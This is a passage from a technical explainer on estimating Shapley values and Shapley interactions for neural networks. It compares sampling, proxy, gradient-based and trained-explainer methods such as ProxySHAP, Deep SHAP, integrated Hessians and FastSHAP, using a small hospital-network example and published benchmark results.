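I({i, j}) = Σ ± ( q! (n − 2 − q)! / (n − 1)! ) × v(T)

The sum runs over all coalitions T, and q is the number of features in T other than i and j. The sign is positive if T contains both or neither of i and j, and negative if it contains exactly one. In the running example, evaluating the coalition {fever, cough, age} gives 3, which contributes to all six pairs. It adds 3 × 1/6 = 0.5 to each interaction between two of these features, and subtracts 3 × 1/3 = 1 from the record number's interaction with each of them.

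SHAP-IQ draws coalitions at random, divides each term by the probability of drawing that coalition and averages the results. The estimates are unbiased, but those from single draws vary widely. Suppose the method evaluates the empty and full coalitions and draws the others with Kernel SHAP's probabilities. If it draws {fever}, its estimate of the interaction between fever and cough is −17.3. If it draws {fever, cough}, the estimate is 15.7. The exact value is −8, and the average needs many draws to get near it. For single features, SHAP-IQ is identical to the unbiased variant of Kernel SHAP, which Covert and Lee found much less accurate than the original.

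There are few very small and very large coalitions, so SHAP-IQ evaluates all of them when the budget allows and samples only the middle sizes. In the running example, evaluating every coalition of one or three features narrows the range of single draws to −11.3 to −1.3. In tests on film reviews and photographs with 14 features each, SHAP-IQ was more accurate than permutation sampling.

*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduced the noise further by sorting the coalitions into groups called strata. For fever and cough, all coalitions in a stratum keep the same subset of the two symptoms and the same number of other features. With 14 tokens, each pair has 52 strata. Every coalition belongs to exactly one stratum for each pair, so each evaluation still updates all pairs. SVARM-IQ averages the values within each stratum and combines the averages with fixed weights.

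Only differences within strata then add noise. For example, {fever, age} and {fever, record number} share a stratum but have the values 6 and 5. Once every stratum in the running example contains at least one value, the estimate for fever and cough must lie between −8.67 and −7.33.

### Regression on what the single features leave over

KernelSHAP-IQ, the extension of Kernel SHAP by Fumagalli and colleagues, replaces these averages with a sequence of regressions:

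1. Fit one credit per feature, as Kernel SHAP does.
2. Subtract the fitted values from v. The remainder is what the single features leave unexplained.
3. Fit the remainder with one unknown per pair. A pair contributes −½ times its interaction to every coalition that contains exactly one of its two features, and nothing to the others.

In the running example, the linear function was 4 points too low for the eight coalitions with exactly one symptom and correct for the rest. An interaction of −8 between fever and cough adds −½ × (−8) = 4 points to only those eight coalitions, so the second regression fits perfectly.

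Fumagalli and colleagues proved that with suitable weights and all coalitions included, this procedure returns the Shapley interaction index for pairs. The smallest and largest coalitions need a very large weight, much like the empty and full ones in Kernel SHAP. For triples and larger groups, the method continues in the same way, fitting each order to what the previous ones left over. For these groups it relies on a conjecture that they checked numerically but could not prove. Poor estimates for pairs also lead to poor estimates for triples.

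Pairwise Shapley interactions depend only on the even part of the game, because a pair contributes the same amount to a coalition and to its complement. OddSHAP leaves out the even terms, so it cannot estimate these interactions.

In 2024, Fumagalli and colleagues tested KernelSHAP-IQ on DistilBERT with 14 tokens, a vision transformer with 16 patches, ResNet18 with 14 superpixels and several tabular models, including the house-price network with 8 features. On the house-price network, KernelSHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ. On DistilBERT, it was about as accurate as SVARM-IQ for pairs and more accurate for triples. A simpler variant that fits interactions of all orders in one regression did well with few model evaluations, but its estimates do not converge to the exact values.

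These results showed that regression could control the noise in small games. For 196 patches, however, the regression has 19,110 unknowns, so it needs at least that many coalitions and a matrix with 365 million entries.

### Searching for a few large interactions

Language models often have hundreds of input features, so even listing the candidate groups is impractical. SPEX, by Kang and colleagues, avoids listing them by assuming that only a few terms in the Fourier basis are large. The running example fits this assumption, since only 5 of its 16 terms are nonzero: a constant, one each for fever, cough and age, and one for fever and cough together.

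Suppose a game had only one large term, for an unknown group of features. Switching one feature in or out of every sampled coalition reverses the term's sign if the feature belongs to the group and changes nothing otherwise. Testing n features one by one would take n comparisons. SPEX instead switches sets of features, chosen using a code designed to correct errors in digital transmission. About 5 log₂ n comparisons then identify any group of up to five features, even with some noise.

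To separate several large terms, SPEX samples coalitions in patterns that group the terms into 256 bins. If few terms are large, many of these are the only large term in their bin, and the code can identify them. SPEX uses three such patterns and relies on the terms it has already identified to separate those that share a bin. This takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n evaluations in total, or 25,500 for 100 features and 38,300 for 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 features therefore adds 50% more evaluations, while the number of pairs grows about a hundredfold.

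Tens of thousands of calls to a large language model are still a lot for one explanation. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, needs about a tenth as many. It draws coalitions at random, fits gradient boosted trees to the model's outputs and extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. In total running time, it was about three times as fast as SPEX at the same accuracy on DistilBERT and five times as fast on CLIP, a network that compares images with captions.

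The trees work well because large interactions in these models tend to contain smaller ones. A boosted tree grows one test at a time, adding whichever test most improves the fit. If "never" has some effect alone, the tree can test for it first and then capture its joint effect with "fails". But suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. Its average output is ½ with or without the first word, so testing for that word alone doesn't improve the fit, and the tree may miss the pair. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, boosted trees did much worse on games with such isolated interactions.

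The largest budget in the main experiments was 8n log₂ n evaluations for n features, or about 5,300 for a text of 100 sentences and 36,900 for a review of 512 words. At a tenth of a second per evaluation, the text would take about nine minutes and the review about an hour.

The players can also be parts of the network. Butler and colleagues used the attention heads, which pass information between tokens, in three layers of the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. The value of a coalition was the model's accuracy on history questions with the other heads switched off. Deleting heads based on the interaction estimates left a more accurate model than deleting them based on additive scores. Interactions between heads in the same layer were much stronger in the later layers.

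### ProxySHAP

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues published in May 2026, also fits trees to the network's game but computes the interactions differently:

1. Sample m coalitions without repeats, choosing each size with equal probability.
2. Evaluate the network on each coalition.
3. Train boosted trees to predict v(S) from the list of features that S contains.
4. Compute the trees' interactions exactly with the leaf-by-leaf formula.
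5. Optionally, estimate the interactions of the residual, which is the difference between the network's game and the trees' predictions, and add them.

As in Regression MSR, linearity is what allows the method to add the two sets of results.

ProxySHAP saves a lot of computation by working directly from a tree's leaves instead of its Fourier terms. A tree of depth eight has at most 256 leaves but can produce up to 65,536 Fourier terms. In timing tests on nine datasets, working from the leaves was usually between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast as extracting and converting the Fourier terms. To limit the number of terms, the version of ProxySPEX in this comparison keeps only the largest ones, enough to make up 95% of the sum of all the terms' squares. This truncation, which ProxySHAP doesn't need, reduces accuracy. As Thies and colleagues raised the threshold above 95%, ProxySPEX's estimates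 moved closer to ProxySHAP's.

Without step 5, the results are exact for the trees but not for the network, and some error can remain even after sampling every coalition. Two features that never appear together on a path get an interaction of exactly 0. This may mean that the network does not combine them, or only that the trees did not capture the interaction.

### When to correct the proxy

Step 5 applies SHAP-IQ to the residual, reusing the coalitions that trained the trees. With enough samples, this removes the trees' systematic error, but it adds SHAP-IQ's noise, which grows quickly with the size of the group of features.

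The noise comes from rare coalitions with large multipliers. With 30 features, the coalition that contains only a given pair has weight 1/29 in that pair's interaction, but the chance of drawing it is 1 in 13,485. SHAP-IQ divides the weight by the probability, so it multiplies the coalition's value by 13,485/29 = 465. The table repeats the calculation for other group sizes. The last column is the squared multiplier times the probability, which is roughly what the coalition adds to the variance of a single draw if its value is 1.

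| Group | Chance of drawing exactly this group | Multiplier | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 in 930 | 31 | 1 |
| Pair | 1 in 13,485 | 465 | 16 |
| Triple | 1 in 125,860 | 4,495 | 161 |

For a group of k features, this contribution grows in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹. Thies and colleagues proved that for k of two or more, the variance of the whole estimate has an upper bound that grows at the same rate. The bound is proportional to

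B² × nᵏ⁻¹ / m

where B is the largest absolute value of the game that SHAP-IQ is applied to. Here that game is the residual, so B is the trees' largest error, and better trees make the correction less noisy. For single features, log n takes the place of nᵏ⁻¹, which explains why the correction works so well in Regression MSR. Strictly, the proof assumes independent samples and a fixed game, whereas ProxySHAP's residual depends on the same coalitions that the correction uses. Splitting the coalitions between the two steps would avoid this dependence, but it made the estimates worse.

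Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 features. For larger games, they advise using it only if m is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. For pairs among 60 features, nᵏ⁻¹ is only 60, but in their medium-sized games the correction needed budgets above 10,000. With enough evaluations, it improved pairwise estimates in games with up to 90 features. For triples, it made estimates worse above 30 features, even at large budgets.

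### Results on 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets and explained 30 inputs from each. They measured the error as the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared exact interactions. A score of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10%. Sorting the datasets by the model explained shows what the tests cover:

| Model | Datasets | Features |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a neural network for tables | 22 | 12–25 |
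| DistilBERT and image networks | 6 | 14–25 |
| Graph neural networks | 2 | 25 and 35 |
| Boosted trees | 24 | 30–1,776 |

ProxySHAP had the lowest error on most datasets, often by a factor of ten or more. Previously, ProxySPEX had been the best choice for small budgets and KernelSHAP-IQ for large ones, and ProxySHAP generally beat both. KernelSHAP-IQ still had lower error for pairs on some datasets with about 30 features and large budgets. Using a linear regression with one term per interaction instead of the trees also sometimes gave more accurate estimates, but this becomes impractical with many features.

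The comparison between ProxySHAP and ProxySPEX used the same default tree settings for both, although ProxySPEX normally tunes its trees. Using the same settings isolates the effect of the extraction step but may understate how well ProxySPEX can perform. On the datasets with more than 1,000 features, however, switching to 2,000 shallow trees helped ProxySHAP but not ProxySPEX.

Thies and colleagues acknowledge that boosted trees may also have an unfair advantage as a proxy when the model being explained is itself made of boosted trees. This can't fully explain ProxySHAP's lead, because it also led on the neural networks. But as in the tests of single-feature estimators, the larger games (here, those with more than 35 features) all came from tree ensembles, so ProxySHAP's error on networks with that many features is unknown.

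The third premise is false for a network with a few dozen features, because a user with enough compute for SHAP values can also estimate pairwise interactions. A default Kernel SHAP explanation of the hospital's 30-feature network evaluates 2,108 coalitions, and a proxy can estimate all 435 pairwise interactions from the same evaluations. The choice of sampling scheme made little difference to ProxySHAP in the tests. The proxy adds only the time needed to fit the trees and compute their interactions.

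### Explaining how CLIP matches images and captions

CLIP scores how well an image and a caption match. Single-feature scores can show that the word "dog" and a certain patch both matter, but not that the network matches one with the other. Thies and colleagues estimated these pairwise effects for 200 images with captions, using two versions of CLIP. Each game had about 60 to 72 features (image patches and text tokens), or about 1,770 to 2,556 pairs. For the version with smaller patches, a search first selected 72 features, so the estimates do not cover all 19,110 pairs of patches.

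The budgets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 calls to CLIP. At the lower end, there are fewer calls than pairs, so an ordinary regression with one unknown per pair has no unique solution. Exact values could not feasibly be computed, so the test used each explanation to rank the features. It then added features to an empty input or removed them from the full one, most important first. A better explanation should make the score rise faster as features are added and fall faster as they are removed.

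By this measure, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX or FIxLIP, an earlier regression method designed for this task, for the same computing time. The correction made ProxySHAP take about ten times as long and did not improve the explanations. The target was the faithful Banzhaf index, a relative of Faith-Shap that weights all coalitions equally, so the bound for Shapley interactions does not directly explain this result.

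CLIP processes the image and the caption separately and compares them only at the end, so a program can pair every masked image with every masked caption it has already processed. This yielded about 280,000 coalition values from 1,000 calls in the version with larger patches.

### Checking an estimate without exact values

A good ranking does not guarantee that each pair's score is accurate. For a large network, a user can instead test the proxy on coalitions not used to fit it. Let r be the proxy's root-mean-square error on such coalitions when each feature is equally likely to be in or out. Butler and colleagues note that the Fourier basis links this error to the accuracy of the terms. The squared errors of all the terms add up to r².

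So no single term can be off by more than r. A pair's Banzhaf interaction is four times its Fourier term, so its error is at most 4r. If r is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, no pair is off by more than 0.2. Most pairs must be far more accurate, because the squared errors of all the terms add up to at most r². With 66 features, there are 2,145 pairs, and the root-mean-square error over them is at most 4r/√2145, or about 0.004.

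This test needs perhaps a thousand extra evaluations, and r is itself an estimate from that sample. The test also gives no comparable guarantee for Shapley interactions, which put much more weight than Banzhaf interactions on very small and very large coalitions. Such coalitions almost never occur when each of 66 features is included or excluded at random, so a proxy can fit the typical coalitions well and be wrong about these. For large networks, Banzhaf interactions are therefore easier to verify, although their scores do not add up to the prediction.

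## Faster methods that use the network's internals or a trained explainer

Sampling methods such as Kernel SHAP and ProxySHAP need only a network's outputs, and they start over for each prediction. A hospital that owns its network can save time by using the network's weights and gradients, or by training a second network in advance to predict the explanations.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off between model-agnostic estimators, which are flexible but random, and model-specific ones, which use the model's internals and are much faster but rely on assumptions about the model. Those assumptions hold exactly for trees but not for most neural networks, where the resulting error remains however long the program runs. A trained explainer needs only the network's outputs, but its error for a particular patient is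 hard to determine.

### Deep SHAP

A network is a chain of simple components, and the SHAP values of each component are easy to compute. Lundberg and Lee combined these values in Deep SHAP, a method for whole networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares every unit's value for the input with its value for a reference input.

1. Run the network on the patient and on the reference patient, and record every unit's value in both runs.
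2. Compute the SHAP values of each component separately. In a weighted sum, each input's credit is its weight times its change. An activation function such as a ReLU has only one input, which gets all the credit.
3. Divide each credit by the change in the corresponding input. The result is a *multiplier*, an average slope between the two runs.
4. Multiply the multipliers backwards along each path from the output to a feature, as in the chain rule of calculus, and add up the paths. Multiply the total by the feature's own change.

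In the running example, the hidden unit is max(0, F + C − 1). Its input rises from −1 for the reference patient to 1 for the patient, and its output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is ½. Fever and cough each raise the input by 1, so each gets a credit of ½ for the unit's output. The unit has weight −8 in the score, so it contributes −4 to each symptom's credit. Adding each symptom's direct effect of 5 gives 1, the exact SHAP value.

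The result is exact because fever and cough are interchangeable, so an equal split is correct. Suppose the unit were max(0, 2F + C − 1) instead. It outputs 1 for fever alone, 0 for cough alone and 2 for both, so the exact SHAP values are 1.5 and 0.5. Deep SHAP divides the output's change of 2 by the input's change of 3 and gives 4/3 and 2/3. These values are wrong because Deep SHAP uses one average slope for all coalitions, but cough affects the output only when fever is present.

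Stacking nonlinear units causes another error. In the variant where the score is 1 for a patient over 60 with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, a single unit, max(0, F + C + A − 2), can compute the score, and Deep SHAP then correctly gives each feature ⅓. Two units in sequence can also compute it, the first being max(0, F + C − 1) and the second max(0, first unit + A − 1). Deep SHAP then splits the second unit's credit equally between age and the first unit, and splits the first unit's share equally between the two symptoms. Fever and cough get ¼ each and age gets ½, although the two networks give the same output for all feature values between 0 and 1.

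*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) examines a partial remedy called the RevealCancel rule. The rule sorts a unit's inputs into those that push it up and those that push it down, then computes exact SHAP values for the two groups. In max(0, F − 2C), fever turns the unit on and cough turns it off. The output is 0 for both the patient and the reference patient, so the basic rule gives both symptoms 0. RevealCancel gives the exact values, ½ for fever and −½ for cough. The paper also proposes a modified version, which was more accurate than both rules on a ReLU with four inputs.

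The original Deep SHAP used the average input as its only reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee instead run it once for each background row and average the results, so it approximates marginal SHAP values. In their test on small photographs, a single black reference gave dark regions too little credit, and using 1,000 random references fixed this. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) extends the method to chains of different models. For example, if a network extracts features for a tree ensemble, interventional Tree SHAP explains the trees and Deep SHAP passes the credits back through the network.

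### Expected gradients

A gradient shows how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature, and one backward pass computes it for all features. But the gradient at the patient's own values can be misleading. In the running example, it is −3 for fever because the hidden unit is already on.

Integrated gradients, an earlier method, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the patient and multiplies each feature's average by the feature's change. For fever, the gradient is 5 on the first half of the line and −3 on the second half, so the credit is 1. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, extended this to many references and called the result *expected gradients*:

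φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f( x′ + α(x − x′) ) / ∂xᵢ ]

Here x′ is a random background row and α is a random position on the line, between 0 and 1. Each draw takes one gradient computation.

Expected gradients satisfies *completeness*, which means the credits add up to the prediction minus the average output for the background rows. It also satisfies *implementation invariance*, which means two networks that compute the same function get the same credits. Deep SHAP satisfies completeness but not implementation invariance, as the last two rows of the table show. Each cell lists the credits for fever and cough, followed by age where the network uses it.

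| Network | Exact SHAP values | Deep SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, F + C − 1) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| max(0, 2F + C − 1) | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.33, 0.67 |
| One unit for all three features | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Two units in sequence | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ¼, ¼, ½ | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |

The second row shows that integrated gradients can also differ from the exact SHAP values, because it computes the *Aumann–Shapley value* instead. This is the Shapley value of a game in which each feature is divided into countless pieces that join in random order. At any moment, about the same fraction of every feature has joined, so the input moves along the straight line. In SHAP, a coalition contains each feature entirely or not at all. Drawing more samples brings expected gradients closer to the average Aumann–Shapley value over the background rows rather than to the SHAP values.

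Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on 18 measures of whether a method finds the important features in synthetic data. Expected gradients scored higher on 17 of them, mostly by small margins. The researchers mainly wanted to control explanations during training, for example by penalising a network when neighbouring pixels get very different credits. On one set of small photographs, this penalty made the network more robust to noise but reduced its accuracy from 93% to 85%.

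### Integrated Hessians

Second derivatives measure how one feature changes the effect of another, so they can provide interaction values. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, noticed that a feature's integrated gradient is itself a differentiable function of the input. Applying integrated gradients to it again shows how much feature j contributed to the credit of feature i:

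Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫∫ αβ × ∂²f( x′ + αβ(x − x′) ) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The method is called *integrated Hessians*, after the matrix of second derivatives. Its results form a symmetric matrix. Each row adds up to the integrated gradient for one feature, and all the entries together add up to the difference in output between the patient and the reference. The SHAP interaction matrix has the same layout but different entries.

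A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are 0 wherever they exist. All the interaction comes from changes in the gradient where the linear pieces meet. In the running example, fever's gradient jumps from 5 to −3 at F + C = 1 but is constant on both sides, so integrated Hessians misses the interaction completely. Tsang and colleagues raise the same objection to defining interactions by mixed derivatives in general.

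Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing each ReLU with a SoftPlus, a smooth curve of similar shape, without retraining the network. A sharper curve stays closer to the original network but requires more points along the line for an accurate result. The table compares results for the ReLU network and the product form 5F + 5C − 8FC + A, which has the same value as the network for every coalition.

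| Method | Fever's main effect | Each fever–cough cell |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP interaction values, either form | 5 | −4 |
| Integrated Hessians, product form | 3 | −2 |
| Integrated Hessians, ReLU replaced by a very sharp SoftPlus | 2.39 | −1.39 |
| Integrated Hessians, original ReLU | 1 | 0 |

Integrated Hessians counts half of the product's interaction as main effects. It also gives the two forms different values because they behave differently when features are partly present. It can still help find important pairs, but its values are not comparable with SHAP interaction values.

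Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 1,235 features to predict how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. Venetoclax had the largest effect, but its credit varied widely between samples. Integrated Hessians attributed part of this variation to a strong negative interaction with artemisinin, and separate data confirmed that interaction.

Integrated Hessians was also much faster than sampling for large inputs. Estimating all pairwise Shapley interactions for 1,000 inputs of 500 features would have taken about 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples. The advantage is probably smaller now, because that sampler handled each pair separately, while newer estimators such as ProxySHAP use every evaluation for all pairs.

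Deep SHAP can also produce interactions as Tree SHAP does, by taking the difference between two runs. In the running example, this gives the exact interaction of −8 between fever and cough. Janizek and colleagues describe a similar, earlier method for DNA sequences. For larger networks, the errors of both runs affect the result.

### FastSHAP

Kernel SHAP solves a new regression for every patient, even if it has just explained a nearly identical one. *Amortised* methods spread the cost over many predictions by training a network, the *explainer*, to produce the credits directly. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, use the Kernel SHAP objective as the explainer's training loss:

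1. Draw a patient from the training data and several coalitions with Kernel SHAP's probabilities, each paired with its complement.
2. Let the explainer predict a credit for every feature.
3. Add an equal share of any shortfall to each credit, so that they add up to v(all) − v(∅).
4. For each coalition, compare v(S) with v(∅) plus the credits of its features. Adjust the explainer's weights to reduce the squared error.

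Training the explainer does not require exact SHAP values. A few dozen coalitions provide little information about one patient, but the explainer also learns from similar patients. With unlimited data and a flexible enough explainer, minimizing the loss gives the exact SHAP values. Step 3 provably never moves the credits further from the exact values.

On datasets with 12 to 96 features, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations to match one pass through FastSHAP's explainer, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. FastSHAP worked with baseline, marginal and conditional removal. By default it uses a *surrogate*, a copy of the model trained to predict the original's output from incomplete inputs. The surrogate approximates conditional removal and needs only one call per coalition.

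Jethani and colleagues also explained predictions for 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class dataset, dividing each into 196 patches. To test the explanations, they removed the most important patches or kept only those, and measured how often another network still gave the original label. Each score averages this accuracy over different numbers of patches. A good explanation scores low when the important patches are removed and high when only they are kept.

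| Method | Training, minutes | 1,000 explanations, minutes | Score, removing | Score, keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, zero baseline | – | 1,090 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Kernel SHAP, surrogate | 73 | 586 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Deep SHAP | – | 6.0 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | – | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| FastSHAP | 146 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

FastSHAP had the best score for removal and the second-best for keeping. Kernel SHAP's estimates are very noisy at its default budget when there are 196 features, so FastSHAP's advantage over it does not mean that the explainer is better than exact SHAP values.

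An explainer can also learn from precomputed explanations. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) first runs a sampling estimator on texts, then trains a language network to reproduce the resulting scores, one per token. This is simpler than FastSHAP's training, but it requires compute up front to produce reliable explanations.

### Vision transformers

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, applied FastSHAP's objective to vision transformers that split an image into 196 patches. These networks can remove a patch by ignoring it in their attention layers, but without further training their predictions became unreliable when many patches were missing. Covert and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the classifier on incomplete images, so the explanations describe the fine-tuned classifier rather than the original.

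The resulting explainer, ViT Shapley, was about as accurate as Kernel SHAP with 120,000 evaluations per image. On X-rays of bones and joints, removing patches in ViT Shapley's order of importance lowered the average probability of the correct class to 0.31, compared with 0.54 for the next-best method and 0.85 for random removal. ViT Shapley also did best in a related test on photographs when a separately trained network classified the incomplete images, so its lead did not depend on the classifier used to train it.

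Covert and colleagues proved that the explainer's average error is at most

√( 2H × (L − L*) )

where L is the explainer's loss and L* is the loss that the exact SHAP values would achieve. H is the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(n − 1), which is about 5.9 for 196 patches. Reducing the loss therefore reduces the maximum possible error. But L* is unknown, and it is usually above 0 because even exact SHAP values cannot reproduce a nonlinear game. The loss can thus show which of two explainers has the tighter bound, but not how accurate either is. The bound is also an average over images and guarantees nothing for a particular one.

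### OperatorSHAP

FastSHAP requires every input to have the same features, but *neural operators*, networks that predict physical processes such as air flow, accept measurements from any grid of points. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer that is itself a neural operator. It predicts credit as a density over space, and adding up the density over a region gives that region's credit. The target is the Aumann–Shapley value, which the ordinary Shapley values of smooth games approach as the grid becomes finer.

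The next table gives the correlation with reference values on a simulation of shallow water. The reference values came from Regression MSR with 300,000 evaluations, while the sampling methods in the table used 1,024, or 2,048 for the largest grid. The yes-or-no output is 1 if the prediction is closer to the prediction for the full input than to the one for the baseline.

| Output | Grid points | Kernel SHAP | Regression MSR | Integrated gradients | OperatorSHAP |
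|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | 64 | 0.970 | 0.949 | 0.729 | 0.996 |
| Predicted value | 256 | 0.927 | 0.850 | 0.915 | 0.964 |
| Predicted value | 1,024 | 0.136 | 0.910 | 0.898 | 0.923 |
| Yes or no | 64 | 0.917 | 0.912 | – | 0.992 |
| Yes or no | 256 | 0.539 | 0.728 | – | 0.978 |
| Yes or no | 1,024 | 0.010 | 0.909 | – | 0.964 |

Training a separate explainer for each output worked on all three grids. For the yes-or-no output, the correlation for integrated gradients is undefined because a step function has a gradient of 0 almost everywhere, which makes all the credits 0. Kernel SHAP failed on the largest grid because it had only two evaluations per unknown.

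OperatorSHAP was less accurate than both sampling methods on air flow around a cylinder, measured on irregular grids. Its correlation for the predicted value was 0.946, while theirs exceeded 0.98. For predicted values, integrated gradients was about as accurate as OperatorSHAP on most datasets, and it took only 1.5 to 1.9 times as long on the datasets where it matched OperatorSHAP's fit. OperatorSHAP doesn't yet estimate interactions between regions.

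### When training pays off

Training an explainer pays off once the number of predictions exceeds

training cost / (cost per explanation by sampling − cost per explanation by the explainer)

On Imagenette, FastSHAP took 146 minutes to train and then explained each image about 65 seconds faster than Kernel SHAP, so it made up for its training time after 135 images. On a second image dataset, training took 694 minutes and each explanation was 27 seconds faster, so it took about 1,530 images. Deep SHAP needs only 0.36 seconds per image, so compared with that method, FastSHAP would need about 24,500 images to make up for its training time on Imagenette.

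Whether training an explainer saves computation depends just as much on the accuracy required. Covert, Kim and Lee trained theirs on 9,469 images for 100 rounds, with 32 coalitions per image per round, or about 30 million evaluations. Kernel SHAP needs 120,000 evaluations per image to match its accuracy, so training saves evaluations after about 250 images. If the SHAP library's default of 2,440 evaluations is accurate enough, training saves evaluations only after about 12,400 images. These figures leave out the computation needed to update the explainer itself.

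For the hospital's 30-feature network, suppose training the explainer uses 10,000 patients, 32 coalitions per patient and 100 rounds. That is 32 million coalitions, as many as Kernel SHAP would use to explain about 15,200 patients at 2,108 coalitions each. The number of background rows does not affect this comparison if both methods use the same rows. If the hospital retrains its network every year and explains 10,000 predictions a year, training the explainer takes more computation than it saves, although it may still be worthwhile if doctors need the explanation immediately.

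Stiller and colleagues report break-even points of 11,000 to 370,000 explanations for OperatorSHAP and acknowledge that few users outside industry need that many before the model changes. The tensor network of Heidari and colleagues involves a similar trade-off on a smaller scale, because one fitted model covers a group of similar inputs.

### The main choices for a network

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Error control | Interactions |
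|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP and successors | Outputs | Hundreds to thousands of coalitions per prediction | Compare batches; more samples reduce the error | No |
| Sampled interactions, such as SVARM-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ | Outputs | Similar for a few dozen features; regression needs at least one coalition per pair | Compare repeated runs | Yes |
| Proxies, such as ProxySHAP | Outputs | Similar number of coalitions, plus fitting the proxy | Test on new coalitions; some error can remain without a correction | Yes |
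| Deep SHAP | Weights and unit values | About one forward and one backward pass per background row | None built in; more computation does not remove the error | Only as differences between runs |
| Expected gradients | Gradients | One gradient per draw | More draws reduce the noise, but the target is not the SHAP value | No |
| Integrated Hessians | Second derivatives of a smooth network | Many second-derivative computations per prediction | More points along the line; the target is not the SHAP interaction value | Yes, on a different scale |
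| Trained explainers, such as FastSHAP | Outputs and training data | Hours of training, then about one pass per prediction | Loss on new data; no guarantee for one prediction | Not in FastSHAP or OperatorSHAP |
| Enumeration | Outputs | 2ⁿ coalitions, practical up to about 20 to 30 features | Exact for the chosen game | Yes |
| Certified bounds, such as VeriSHAP | Weights | Seconds to minutes for some small networks | Guaranteed bounds | In principle, with two runs per pair |
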